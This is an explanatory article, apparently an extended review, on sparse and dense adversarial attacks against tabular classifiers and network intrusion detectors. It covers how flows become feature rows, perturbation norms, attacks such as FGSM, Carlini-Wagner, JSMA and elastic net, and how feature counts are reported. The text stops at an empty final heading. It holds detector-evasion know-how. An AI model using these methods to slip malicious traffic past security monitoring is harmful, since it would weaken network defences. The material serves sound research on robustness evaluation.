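# How many features an attacker must change: sparse and dense adversarial attacks on tabular data and network traffic

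## How network traffic becomes a table, and what an attacker changes

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most known methods come from image recognition, but many models in use take their input from tables. A bank's model might score a row describing a loan applicant, and a security model a row describing a network connection. An attack on such a model changes values in the row.

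Each column of the table is a feature, one measured property such as the number of bytes sent. A sparse attack changes few features, often by large amounts, while a dense attack changes most or all of them, usually by small amounts. A common argument is that sparse attacks are more realistic because changing two features should be easier than changing forty. This assumes that the attacker controls those features, can change them separately, and needs less effort or takes less risk when changing fewer. These assumptions may fail for network traffic, because the attacker sends packets and a program on the defender's side computes the features from them.

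### From packets to a row

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when it finds an attack. Many of these systems, at least in research, classify flows. A flow is the packets of one network connection, summarised as one row of statistics. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) gives the usual rule that packets belong to the same flow if they share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A port is a number that marks which program on a machine a packet is for. The transport protocol, most often TCP or UDP, governs how the two machines exchange data.

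Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on intrusion detectors, use the Slowloris attack as their example, and it is a convenient one to follow. The attacker opens many connections to a web server and keeps each of them open as long as possible, to overwhelm the server. Suppose one of those connections carries four packets from the attacker, sent at 0, 20, 50 and 75 seconds and holding 300 bytes between them. (To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the server's replies and the opening handshake.)

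The program that computes the row is the feature extractor. LycoSTand, one such program, sets every feature to zero when a flow starts and updates the values as each packet comes in, as *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes. For the Slowloris connection a small extractor might produce this:

| Feature | Value | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | category |
| Destination port | 80 | category written as a number |
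| Packets sent | 4 | count |
| Bytes sent | 300 | count |
| Duration | 75 s | time |
| Shortest gap between packets | 20 s | time |
| Longest gap between packets | 30 s | time |
| Mean gap between packets | 25 s | time |
| Bytes per second | 4 | rate |

The classifier turns the row into a score for each class and returns the class with the higher score, here benign or malicious.

Real rows are usually wider. Goldschmidt and Chudá found datasets with 10 to 15 features and others with more than 100. The values are mixed because a connection has no common unit of measurement, as an image has brightness, and because designers include whatever might help distinguish an attack from ordinary use. Some columns describe other connections. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, list features that summarise all connections to the same host over the past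 two seconds. They also list features taken from the contents of the packets, such as the number of failed logins.

The row also depends on the extractor. Different tools may compute different values for the same feature from the same packets, according to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025). One reason is that tools differ in how they decide a flow has ended. An idle timeout closes a flow after a set period without packets, while an active timeout closes it after a set total duration, even if packets are still arriving. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that CICFlowMeter, the extractor behind several popular datasets, has something like an idle timeout but no standard active timeout, unlike real-world flow metering. These settings matter a good deal for slow attacks. An extractor with an idle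 timeout of 15 seconds would split the Slowloris connection above into four flows of one packet each, so the classifier would receive four ordinary-looking rows instead of one suspicious row.

### One category, several columns

Most models need numbers as input, so a category such as "TCP" has to be converted into one. Writing TCP as 1, UDP as 2 and ICMP (a protocol for control messages) as 3 would give the protocols an order that they do not have, and the model might learn from it. *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021) gives this as the reason for one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with one 0/1 column for each value it can take. *AutoIDS* (2019) applies it to NSL-KDD, a widely used intrusion dataset, where TCP becomes (0, 0, 1), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP becomes (1, 0, 0). The encoding expands the dataset's 41 original features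 to 122 columns, with 3 for protocols, 70 for services, 11 for connection flags and 38 for the numeric features.

These are encoded columns, the columns of the model's input after the conversion. Their number varies a little with the software. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 123 for the same dataset, and 196 for another with 48 features. Switching from TCP to UDP changes one feature but two encoded columns, so a count of "changed features" depends on whether the researcher used the original table or the encoded one.

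Numeric columns are usually rescaled too. *AutoIDS* first standardizes each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then rescales it to the range from 0 to 1. Without a step like this, a column of byte counts in the millions could outweigh a column of seconds. A reported change of 0.1 is therefore often in rescaled units, and it can mean a few bytes in one column and several minutes in another.

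### Adversarial examples and threat models

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, writes an altered row as x + δ, where x is the original row and δ, the perturbation, lists the change to each column. The altered row is an adversarial example when f(x + δ) ≠ y, where f is the classifier and y is the correct class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that the altered sample should stay similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. The usual score for an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked samples that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants.

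A success rate means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. These goals are the same against a detector with only two classes, because its only possible mistake about a malicious flow is to call it benign. They differ against the models Sheatsley and colleagues trained, which had several classes of attack, because labelling one kind of attack as another would be an error but of little use to an intruder.

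A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can compute which changes to the input would move the score most. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. This attacker may send inputs and observe the scores or only the final labels, or may build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the real one. NIST treats white-box attacks as a test of the worst case and calls black-box attacks the most practical. In network intrusion detection, even the black-box setting can assume too much access, because a detector sends its results to its owner and not to outsiders.

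Papers are most often vague about what the attacker can do, but Zaro (2026) makes this explicit in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. The simulated attacker may change 42 of the 82 numeric features, chosen by the rule that an attacker controls what its own host sends and when. Features that describe the server's responses stay fixed, as do the TCP flags and protocol fields. Zaro also caps how much any one feature may change.

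Setting that cap is one of two standard ways to search for δ. A bounded attack does as much damage as it can while keeping the size of δ within a budget. An unbounded attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the model's classification. Both require a definition of the size of δ.

### Four measures of a perturbation

Take a row with four columns, already rescaled, and the perturbation δ = (0, 3, 0, −4). Four measures are in common use:

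- ℓ0 is the number of entries that are not zero: 2. Applied to the columns of the original table, this is the feature count.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute values: 3 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squares, or ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value: 4.

The perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) changes every feature. Its ℓ0 is 4, its ℓ1 is 4, its ℓ2 is 2 and its ℓ∞ is 1. The first perturbation is smaller than this one by ℓ0 but larger by the other three measures, so a claim that one attack makes "smaller" changes than another is meaningless unless the author names the measure. ℓ0 is also the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the size of the changes. Doubling every entry of δ doubles the other three measures but leaves ℓ0 unchanged.

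Small values of ℓ∞ can also mislead. Zaro's budgets apply to features after a log transform and rescaling, so a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.9 in its original units, and a budget of 0.5 by about 5.

These measures came into wide use with images, where their purpose is fairly clear. Every pixel has a value on the same scale, from 0 to 255, and people can't see a small enough perturbation. A person still recognises a perturbed stop sign, so the original label is still correct and a model that changes its answer is wrong.

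None of this carries over to a table. Anyone can see that 340 is not 300, and He and colleagues note that changes to feature values are easy to spot. But spotting a change requires both rows, and the owner of a detector receives only the altered one. The columns also don't share a scale on which a change of ten seconds and a change of ten bytes would be equally visible. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that measures tuned to human perception have no meaning for data that people do not perceive. They choose ℓ0 instead, partly because an attacker may control only certain features. That premise is sensible, but ℓ0 on its own captures it poorly because it limits how many features change, not which ones.

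### Rows that no traffic would produce

If invisibility is the wrong test for network traffic, the obvious replacement is whether the altered traffic could exist and still do its work. Vitorino and colleagues show how far this can diverge from any measure of size. Their Slowloris flow has a shortest gap of 20 seconds between packets and a longest gap of 30, and the server under attack closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence. They consider three altered versions, each of which might fool a classifier:

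| Shortest gap | Longest gap | What it would mean on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | a working attack |
| 18 s | 32 s | harmless: the server hangs up before the late packet arrives |
| 26 s | 24 s | impossible: the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

All three perturbations change two features. The first two each change both features by exactly 2 seconds, so they have the same size under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Only one of them is a usable attack, but no measure of the size of δ distinguishes it from the other.

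The terms used here come from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). The problem space contains real objects, such as programs or sequences of packets, and the feature space contains rows of numbers. The feature mapping φ converts an object z into its row x = φ(z). For network traffic, φ is the feature extractor. A feature-space attack edits x directly, while a problem-space attack edits z and lets the extractor compute the new row. An altered row is realizable if some real, working object would produce it. Of the three rows above, only the first is realizable.

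φ generally has no inverse. Different objects can share a row. For example, sending the Slowloris packets with gaps of 30, 20 and 25 seconds instead of 20, 30 and 25 leaves every value in the earlier table unchanged. Other rows, like the one with gaps of 26 and 24 seconds, correspond to no object. An attacker who has found a promising row must therefore search for changes to the real object that produce a row close to it, and those changes may also move other features. Pierazzi and colleagues also ask designers of problem-space attacks to state which changes are available, what the object must still be able to do afterwards, whether it would look plausible to a person, and whether it would survive any filtering before it reaches the model.

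### The datasets

Three public datasets recur in this research, and all of them contain traffic that researchers staged.

NSL-KDD has the oldest underlying traffic. Tavallaee and colleagues released it in 2009 as a cleaned version of KDD'99, a table with 41 features computed from traffic that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had simulated in 1998. They found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records in KDD'99 were duplicates, and removed them. The remaining records still come from the 1998 simulation, and the dataset's publisher, the University of New Brunswick (UNB), concedes that NSL-KDD may not represent real networks well.

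*Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015 and holds 31 hours of traffic from the commercial generator IXIA PerfectStorm. Goldschmidt and Chudá list 49 features in the dataset and note that later work found wrong labels, simulation artefacts and a lack of variety.

CIC-IDS2017 covers five working days in July 2017 and has more than 80 features extracted with CICFlowMeter, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page. Users have since reported duplicated packets, badly constructed flows and wrong labels, and other researchers have published corrected versions. Goldschmidt and Chudá looked at 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found CIC-IDS2017 in 29% of them, more than any other public dataset. Most of those papers used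 the original version, with the known errors. Zaro started from a corrected release and still discarded 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows because they were exact duplicates or identical rows with contradictory labels.

UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 include the recorded packets as well as the table. NSL-KDD includes only the table, so an experiment that uses only NSL-KDD can change values in the rows but not the packets behind them.

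## Attacks that change few features and attacks that change many

Whether an attack is sparse or dense depends mainly on which of the four measures it tries to keep small. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where the smallest successful perturbation under each measure takes only a line or two of arithmetic to find.

### One model, four perturbations

Suppose a detector uses four rescaled features. It multiplies them by the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, adds the results, and raises an alert if the total is above a threshold. The attacker's row scores 0.8 above that threshold, so the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.8. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.4, while lowering the fourth by the same amount reduces it by only 0.1.

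To minimize the largest single change, which ℓ∞ measures, the attacker should change every feature. Lowering all four by 0.1 gives a reduction of 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.8, and if any feature were left unchanged, another would have to change by more than 0.1. To change as few features as possible, the attacker should lower only the first, by 0.2, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The smallest perturbation in ordinary distance, ℓ2, lowers each feature in proportion to its weight, by 0.8 × weight ÷ 22, where 22 is the sum of the squared weights.

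Now suppose that the first feature can fall by no more than 0.15, perhaps because its value is already close to zero. That takes off only 0.6 of the required 0.8. Lowering the second feature by 0.1 takes off the remaining 0.2, so the sparsest attack now changes two features.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally: (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
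| In proportion to weight: (−0.145, −0.073, −0.036, −0.036) | 4 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.145 |
| First feature only: (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First feature capped: (−0.15, −0.1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The all-feature and one-feature perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm, so reporting only ℓ2 would hide the difference between them. The one-feature perturbation also has the smallest ℓ1 norm, because a unit of change adds the same amount to this norm in every column but moves the model's output most in the column with the largest weight.

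The attacker must change more features as the cap tightens. If the same cap applies to every feature, an attack needs at least two features at a cap of 0.15 and at least three at 0.12, and at 0.1 only the dense perturbation succeeds. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found something similar in image classifiers. They took three attacks that limit ℓ1 and added a cap on the change to any one value. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 (about an eighth of a pixel's range) preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The largest change typically fell by 80%, while the "effective support" (ℓ1² ÷ ℓ2², a count that gives little weight to tiny changes) nearly tripled. In the linear example, the effective support is 1 for the one-feature perturbation, 1.9 for the capped one and 4 for the dense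 one.

The cap had to be applied during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation did worse by as much as 88 percentage points. In the linear example, clipping the one-feature perturbation at 0.15 leaves the score 0.2 above the threshold, and only a new search would find the second feature. An attack may therefore change few features only because the researcher let each one move a long way.

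### Attacks that move every feature

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, but its gradient does much the same job. For a given row, the gradient lists how fast the model's error would rise as each feature increased. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turns this list into a perturbation:

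η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J is the error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the model's parameters, x is the row and y is its correct class. The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves each feature up or down by the same amount ε. A feature with a gradient of 5 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.0001. A feature stays unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero, so the attack is dense by construction.

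On a linear model, FGSM finds the best possible ℓ∞ perturbation, which is the first row of the table above. Goodfellow and colleagues use the linear case to explain why such small changes work. If a model has n features with an average absolute weight of m, moving each feature by ε shifts the score by εmn. With an average absolute weight of 2, shifting the score by 0.8 takes an ε of 0.1 for four features but only 0.001 for 400. A sparse attacker gains nothing from the extra features unless one of them has an unusually large weight. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

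FGSM takes one step using the gradient at the starting point, and on a non-linear model that gradient may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. The usual remedy is to take several smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and clip the total change to any feature at ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this iterative gradient sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is now the more common name, usually for a version that starts from a random point within the limit. When Carlini and Wagner tried to make a digit classifier output a randomly chosen wrong digit, FGSM succeeded on 42% of images and the iterative version on all of them. The extra steps do little to make the attack sparser, because a feature ends at its original value only if its upward and downward steps happen to cancel. A random start also changes every feature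 before the first step.

It is possible to make FGSM sparser by force. Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2022), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, multiplied the perturbation by a mask of zeros and ones, so that only chosen groups of features moved. They used CIC-IDS2017 with 76 features and an ε of 0.01:

| Features allowed to move | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
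| All | 76 | 38.22% |
| Forward, backward and whole-flow statistics | 61 | 23.28% |
| Forward statistics only | 24 | 17.35% |
| Packet-header statistics only | 14 | 0.46% |

"Forward" here means the direction from the machine that opened the connection. About four-fifths of the samples were benign flows, so these rates mostly describe harmless traffic that the model came to label as an attack. The decline is also weaker evidence about sparse attacks than it seems, because an attack designed to be sparse would move the remaining features further, and a masked FGSM does not. In the linear example, masking the last two features leaves a reduction of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which falls short. On Slowhttptest, a slow denial-of-service attack, masking raised the success rate, from 25% of flows with all 76 features to 70% with 61. Presumably the single large step in all 76 features overshot, and the mask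 happened to remove some of the changes that worked against the attack.

DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack produce dense perturbations of a different shape. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, DeepFool treats the network as linear, computes the shortest route to the boundary between classes, and takes a step along it. Because the network isn't linear, DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point until the classification changes. On the linear detector, it would produce the perturbation in the second row of the table in one step, changing every feature but changing those with more weight by more.

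Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches a similar result by a more thorough search. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, and t is the class the attacker wants. When κ is zero, the value Carlini and Wagner used, f is the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score for t, and it is zero once the score for t is at least as high. With a larger κ, the attack looks for an input that the network misclassifies more confidently. The constant c sets the balance between succeeding and staying close to the original row, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works.

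The squared distance makes the result dense. Moving an untouched feature by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the first term, while moving a feature from 0.14 to 0.15 away from its original value adds 0.0029, or 29 times as much. The formula also gives no reward for leaving a feature at exactly its original value, so any feature with even a little influence is worth moving slightly to let the more influential ones move less.

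### Attacks that leave most features alone

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an early sparse attack, gradually adds to the set of features it changes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attack uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each input feature on each of the network's outputs, to compute a saliency map, which ranks features by how useful they would be to the attacker.

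The standard version chooses features in pairs. For features p and q, let α be their combined effect on the score of the wanted class and β their combined effect on the scores of all the other classes. Among pairs with α above zero and β below zero, the attack picks the one with the largest −α × β. It changes both features in that pair, leaves the others as they are, recomputes the derivatives, and picks again. As Norton and Qi (2017) explain in *Adversarial-Playground*, the attack continues until the model outputs the wanted class or the number of changed features passes a limit.

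On small images of digits, Papernot and colleagues' attack, JSMA, succeeded 97.10% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. The changes to those pixels were large. According to Carlini and Wagner, JSMA sets a chosen pixel to fully black or fully white.

The search over pairs is expensive for large inputs. An image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't run JSMA at all on the larger ImageNet photographs. A table with 100 features has only 4,950 pairs, so the cost hardly matters there. But working in pairs has another consequence. On the linear detector JSMA would choose the first and second features together, and so change two where one is enough. (Sheatsley and colleagues' adaptive JSMA, which also respects limits on network features, uses the same kind of map.)

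The elastic net method gets sparsity from a penalty instead. It adds an ℓ1 term to Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, as Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, and a weight β controls how much that term counts. Each round of the search has two parts. First comes an ordinary gradient step, which moves nearly every feature. Then comes a shrinking step:

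new change = sign(old change) × max(|old change| − λ, 0)

The shrinking step moves every change towards zero by λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. Shrinking the perturbation proportional to weight, (−0.145, −0.073, −0.036, −0.036), by 0.05 gives (−0.095, −0.023, 0, 0). This no longer evades the detector, so the next gradient step pushes the features down again, and the first feature's change grows the most because it has the largest weight. A feature with a small weight remains in the perturbation only if the gradient pushes it further in each round than the shrinking step pulls it back.

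In the linear example, the attack's β setting determines how many features change. Suppose the attacker minimises β times ℓ1 plus the square of ℓ2, subject to lowering the score by 0.8. When β is zero, all four features change. When β is 0.2, the best perturbation is (−0.18, −0.04, 0, 0), which changes two. When β is 0.4 or more, it is (−0.2, 0, 0, 0), which changes one. The model and the row are the same in all three cases.

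Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA. It starts with permission to change every feature and withdraws it from one feature at a time:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack on the features that may still change.
2. Multiply each feature's change by the gradient at the altered row, to estimate how much that change contributed.
3. Freeze the feature that contributed least at its original value.
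4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

For the linear detector, the first run gives the proportional perturbation, in which the four features contribute 0.58, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.04 of the required 0.8. The attack freezes the fourth feature, and the remaining three move a little further to make up the difference. It then freezes the third, which leaves the perturbation (−0.16, −0.08, 0, 0). Freezing the second gives the one-feature perturbation. If the first feature can't fall by more than 0.15, this last step fails and the attack still changes two features.

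Carlini and Wagner's attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels when they skipped the multiplication in step 2 and froze whichever pixel had changed least. With the multiplication, it altered 16 pixels on average when the target was a randomly chosen wrong digit, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of JSMA. CaFA, an attack designed for tabular data, uses a variant of the same pruning. The method is greedy and never unfreezes a feature, so Carlini and Wagner claim only that this procedure can't shrink the final set further. A smaller set may exist.

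### Searching for the lowest count

One reason the true minimum is hard to find is that gradients don't help with ℓ0, which counts the changed features. Shrinking one feature's change from 0.2 to 0.1, or even to 0.0001, leaves the count at one. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so the slope is zero everywhere else and gives no direction to follow.

The other is the number of combinations. A table with 100 features has 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion sets of ten. In a linear model, the attacker can ignore nearly all of them by ranking the features by how far each could lower the score, then changing them from the top. This doesn't work for a neural network, because a feature may matter only after another has changed. Exact ℓ0 minimisation is NP-hard in general, as Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) note in *σ-zero*, so no known method solves every case in reasonable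 time as the number of features grows.

Trying every combination of features can be practical on tabular data. NSL-KDD's 41 original features form 820 pairs and 10,660 triples, so an attacker who expects to need two or three changes could try them all. For each combination, the attacker would still have to search for the right values, and that search may miss them if the target is a neural network.

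The σ-zero attack replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation. Each change δᵢ adds δᵢ² ÷ (δᵢ² + σ) to the total, where σ is a small constant, 0.001 by default. A change of 0.2 adds 0.98, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. In the linear example, the dense perturbation scores 3.64 and the one-feature perturbation scores 0.98. The total falls gradually as a change shrinks, so gradient descent can reduce it.

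σ-zero's approximation of the count tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which still counts as an altered value. After every step, σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the altered input still fools the model and lowers it when the input doesn't. For one CIFAR-10 model (small colour photographs) trained to resist attacks, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero altered a median of 11 of the 3,072 input values, compared with 90 for elastic net. Elastic net keeps ℓ1 small, which doesn't guarantee the fewest altered values.

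*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) fixes the number of changed pixels in advance instead of searching for a minimum. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, starts by changing k randomly chosen pixels. At each step it restores a few of them and changes the same number of others, choosing at random but using the gradient to make promising swaps more likely. It sets each new pixel to one of the two extreme values, depending on the sign of the gradient. The attack then runs the model on the result and keeps the swap only if the output is closer to a mistake.

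The last check matters because a sparse attack makes large changes, while gradients describe the effect of small ones. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the gradient's predicted effect for a new pixel and the actual effect was between 0.10 and 0.28. On ImageNet models it was around zero or negative. When the attack accepted every swap without this check, the models classified 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images correctly.

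When allowed to change 20 pixels, the full attack left 3% to 12% of images correctly classified on those nine CIFAR-10 models, while σ-zero left 19% to 37%. Part of that gap arises because the test sets a fixed budget, whereas σ-zero tries to minimise the perturbation. With 50 pixels, the two attacks performed equally well on two of five ImageNet models.

Both of these newer attacks have been tested extensively on images, but their papers include no tests on tables. This matters because every pixel can take any value in the same range, regardless of its neighbours, so an image stays valid when one pixel is moved to an extreme. In a table, raising a connection's duration to its maximum may contradict the packet counts and rates in the same row. Both attacks also need gradients, which decision trees and random forests, both common models for tables, don't have.

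### Early tests on intrusion detectors

Rigaki (2017) made an early comparison on network data, using NSL-KDD, in the master's thesis *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*. The attacks lowered the accuracy of several detectors by 5% to 28% without assuming any knowledge of them. According to Mohammadian and colleagues, the two attacks were FGSM, which is dense, and JSMA, which is sparse. Rigaki and Elragal also published a paper with the same title in 2017.

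Rigaki stresses in the abstract that the method needs "only 6.25% change" between the original and the altered sample, and for that reason calls it a candidate for a practical attack. This is presumably the share of features that JSMA altered, which would be seven or eight of the 122 encoded columns, or two or three of the 41 original features.

Clements and colleagues changed far fewer features in their attack on Kitsune, a detector for networks of internet-connected devices. Kitsune's feature extractor computes about 100 statistics on each packet and the current state of its channel. A set of small neural networks learns to compress and reconstruct these statistics, using traffic that Kitsune's owner assumes is harmless. The networks reconstruct new traffic poorly when it doesn't resemble the training data. This raises the anomaly score, and Kitsune sends an alert if the score exceeds a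 threshold.

Clements and colleagues rebuilt the neural part of Kitsune in another software library and attacked it with full knowledge of the model, using a recording of the Mirai botnet. They took 1,000 random benign samples and ran four attacks on each. All four succeeded every time. The units below are rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values of a feature in the training data:

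| Attack | Features altered | Total change (ℓ1) | ℓ2 | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 108 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 100 | 7.44 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| JSMA | 2.33 | 10.73 | 6.97 | 4.87 |
| Elastic net | 1.21 | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.49 |

(FGSM's largest change is probably a misprint for 1.08. It moves every feature equally, and 108 spread over 100 features is 1.08 each, which also agrees with the ℓ2 value.)

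JSMA's 2.33 may be close to the lowest count it could reach. If the library's version changes features in pairs, as the original does, it can't succeed with fewer than two. Some of elastic net's advantage may therefore come simply from the fact that it can change just one feature.

Counting altered features also exaggerates the difference between the Carlini–Wagner attack and elastic net. The Carlini–Wagner attack altered 100 features, but nearly half of its total change was in one of them, and the other 99 moved by an average of about 0.04. Its effective support, calculated from these averages, is about 4, compared with 100 for FGSM. Both attacks made a large change to the one statistic that mattered most, but elastic net also removed small changes to other features.

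A second experiment, in which Clements and colleagues varied the weight β of elastic net's ℓ1 term, makes this clearer still. Every setting in this table succeeded on all samples:

| β | Features altered | Total change (ℓ1) | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.61 | 5.95 | 3.52 |
| 0.0001 | 78.46 | 5.76 | 3.52 |
| 0.001 | 33.34 | 5.06 | 3.53 |
| 0.01 | 5.51 | 5.17 | 3.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
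| 1 | 1.01 | 4.03 | 4.00 |

The number of changed features falls from 97 to one, while the largest change grows only from 3.52 to 4.00. Most of the 97 changes were so small that removing them made little difference. The attack began to fail at a β of 20 and never succeeded at 100. The paper's abstract gives another average, 1.38 features. All of these numbers are for the same detector and differ because the attack's settings differ.

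A change of 4 in these units is four times the feature's whole range in normal traffic. The paper defines an integrity attack as one that makes malicious traffic pass as harmless, and an availability attack as one that makes harmless traffic look malicious. But the 1,000 samples in its "integrity" test were benign, so success can only have meant a false alarm. An anomaly detector should raise an alert when a statistic is that far outside its normal range, so the well-known one-feature result comes close to describing Kitsune working as intended.

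The labels of the two tests were probably swapped. The formula that Clements and colleagues added to turn the anomaly score into two class scores is also reversed as printed, giving a more anomalous row a higher score for "benign".

Their "availability" test is probably the one that matters to an intruder. The paper doesn't give the starting class of its 1,000 samples, but it says this test is harder partly because many malicious inputs lie outside the normal range and the threshold is much closer to the benign data. These reasons make sense only if the samples were malicious and the attack had to make them look normal.

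When the attacks had to make malicious samples look normal, FGSM succeeded on 4% of them and JSMA on none. The Carlini–Wagner attack and elastic net still succeeded every time, but elastic net now altered an average of 8.74 features, seven times as many as before, and its total change rose from 4.94 to 21.71. This task may be harder because one abnormal value is enough to make a row look abnormal, whereas making a malicious row look normal means correcting most of what is unusual about it. The samples were the 1,000 with scores closest to the threshold, which should have been among the easiest to disguise, so the average number of altered features could well be higher for ordinary malicious traffic.

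These attacks were all in feature space, so even the figure of 8.74 counts edited statistics rather than altered packets. Clements and colleagues suggest that an attacker who understood the feature extractor could craft suitable traffic, but they concede that the size of a change to the features doesn't correspond directly to the change needed on the network.

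## How the number of altered features is counted and reported

The feature count of one attacked sample is the number of columns in which the altered row differs from the original. Published figures, such as the 1.38 features in the attack on Kitsune, are usually averages of this count over many samples. They also depend on what the researcher treats as a column, a difference and a sample, and these choices can change the figure severalfold.

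Papers often call the count "sparsity", which is confusing because a sparse perturbation has a low count. For example, TabAttackBench reports "near-perfect sparsity (99-100%)" for PGD, which means that PGD altered practically every feature.

### What counts as one change

A switch from TCP to UDP alters two encoded columns, so a researcher who counts columns instead of features counts every category switch twice. Reporting the count as a percentage of columns also makes changes to numeric features look rarer. In TabAttackBench, the Adult dataset of US census records has six numeric and eight categorical features, which become 105 columns after encoding. An attack that alters all six numeric features changes 43% of the features but only 6% of the columns. Similarly, Sheatsley and colleagues' average of 4.18 altered features on NSL-KDD is 3.4% of the 123 encoded columns but about 10% of the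 41 original features.

A researcher could also divide by the number of columns that the attack may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) treats only 29 of the encoded NSL-KDD columns as changeable, so four altered columns would be 14% of those.

The definition also sets no minimum size for a change, so an attack that moves a byte count from 300 to 300.0004 has altered the feature, even though no connection carries a fraction of a byte. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. Against one linear model on a breast cancer dataset, the Carlini–Wagner attack altered an average of 29.7 of the 30 features, but the largest change to any feature in a row of data averaged only 0.0009. In the same test, FGSM could move each feature by 0.3. If changes smaller than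 0.001 had been ignored, the Carlini–Wagner count would probably have been close to zero.

Rounding has a similar effect. Most attacks treat every column as a decimal number, so they can produce a fractional number of packets or a protocol that is 0.7 TCP and 0.3 UDP. A researcher may repair such rows afterwards by rounding whole-number features and setting the largest column of each categorical feature to 1 and the others to 0. This repair can change the count greatly. In the 2024 study by He and colleagues, FGSM altered an average of only 3.7 of the 12 features in that version of Adult (102 columns after encoding), although it moves every column with a non-zero gradient. This makes sense if they counted after converting the columns back to categories. With a limit of 0.3, the attack can lower the active column only to 0.7 and raise another only to 0.3, so the original category's column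 is always still the largest.

Repair can also undo the attack. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested this with AURORA, their tool for measuring how well tabular models withstand attacks. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's final labels, changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of rows before repair and 42.9% after it. If a paper reports the success rate from before repair and the feature count from after it, the two figures describe different versions of the altered rows.

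### Ten attacked samples

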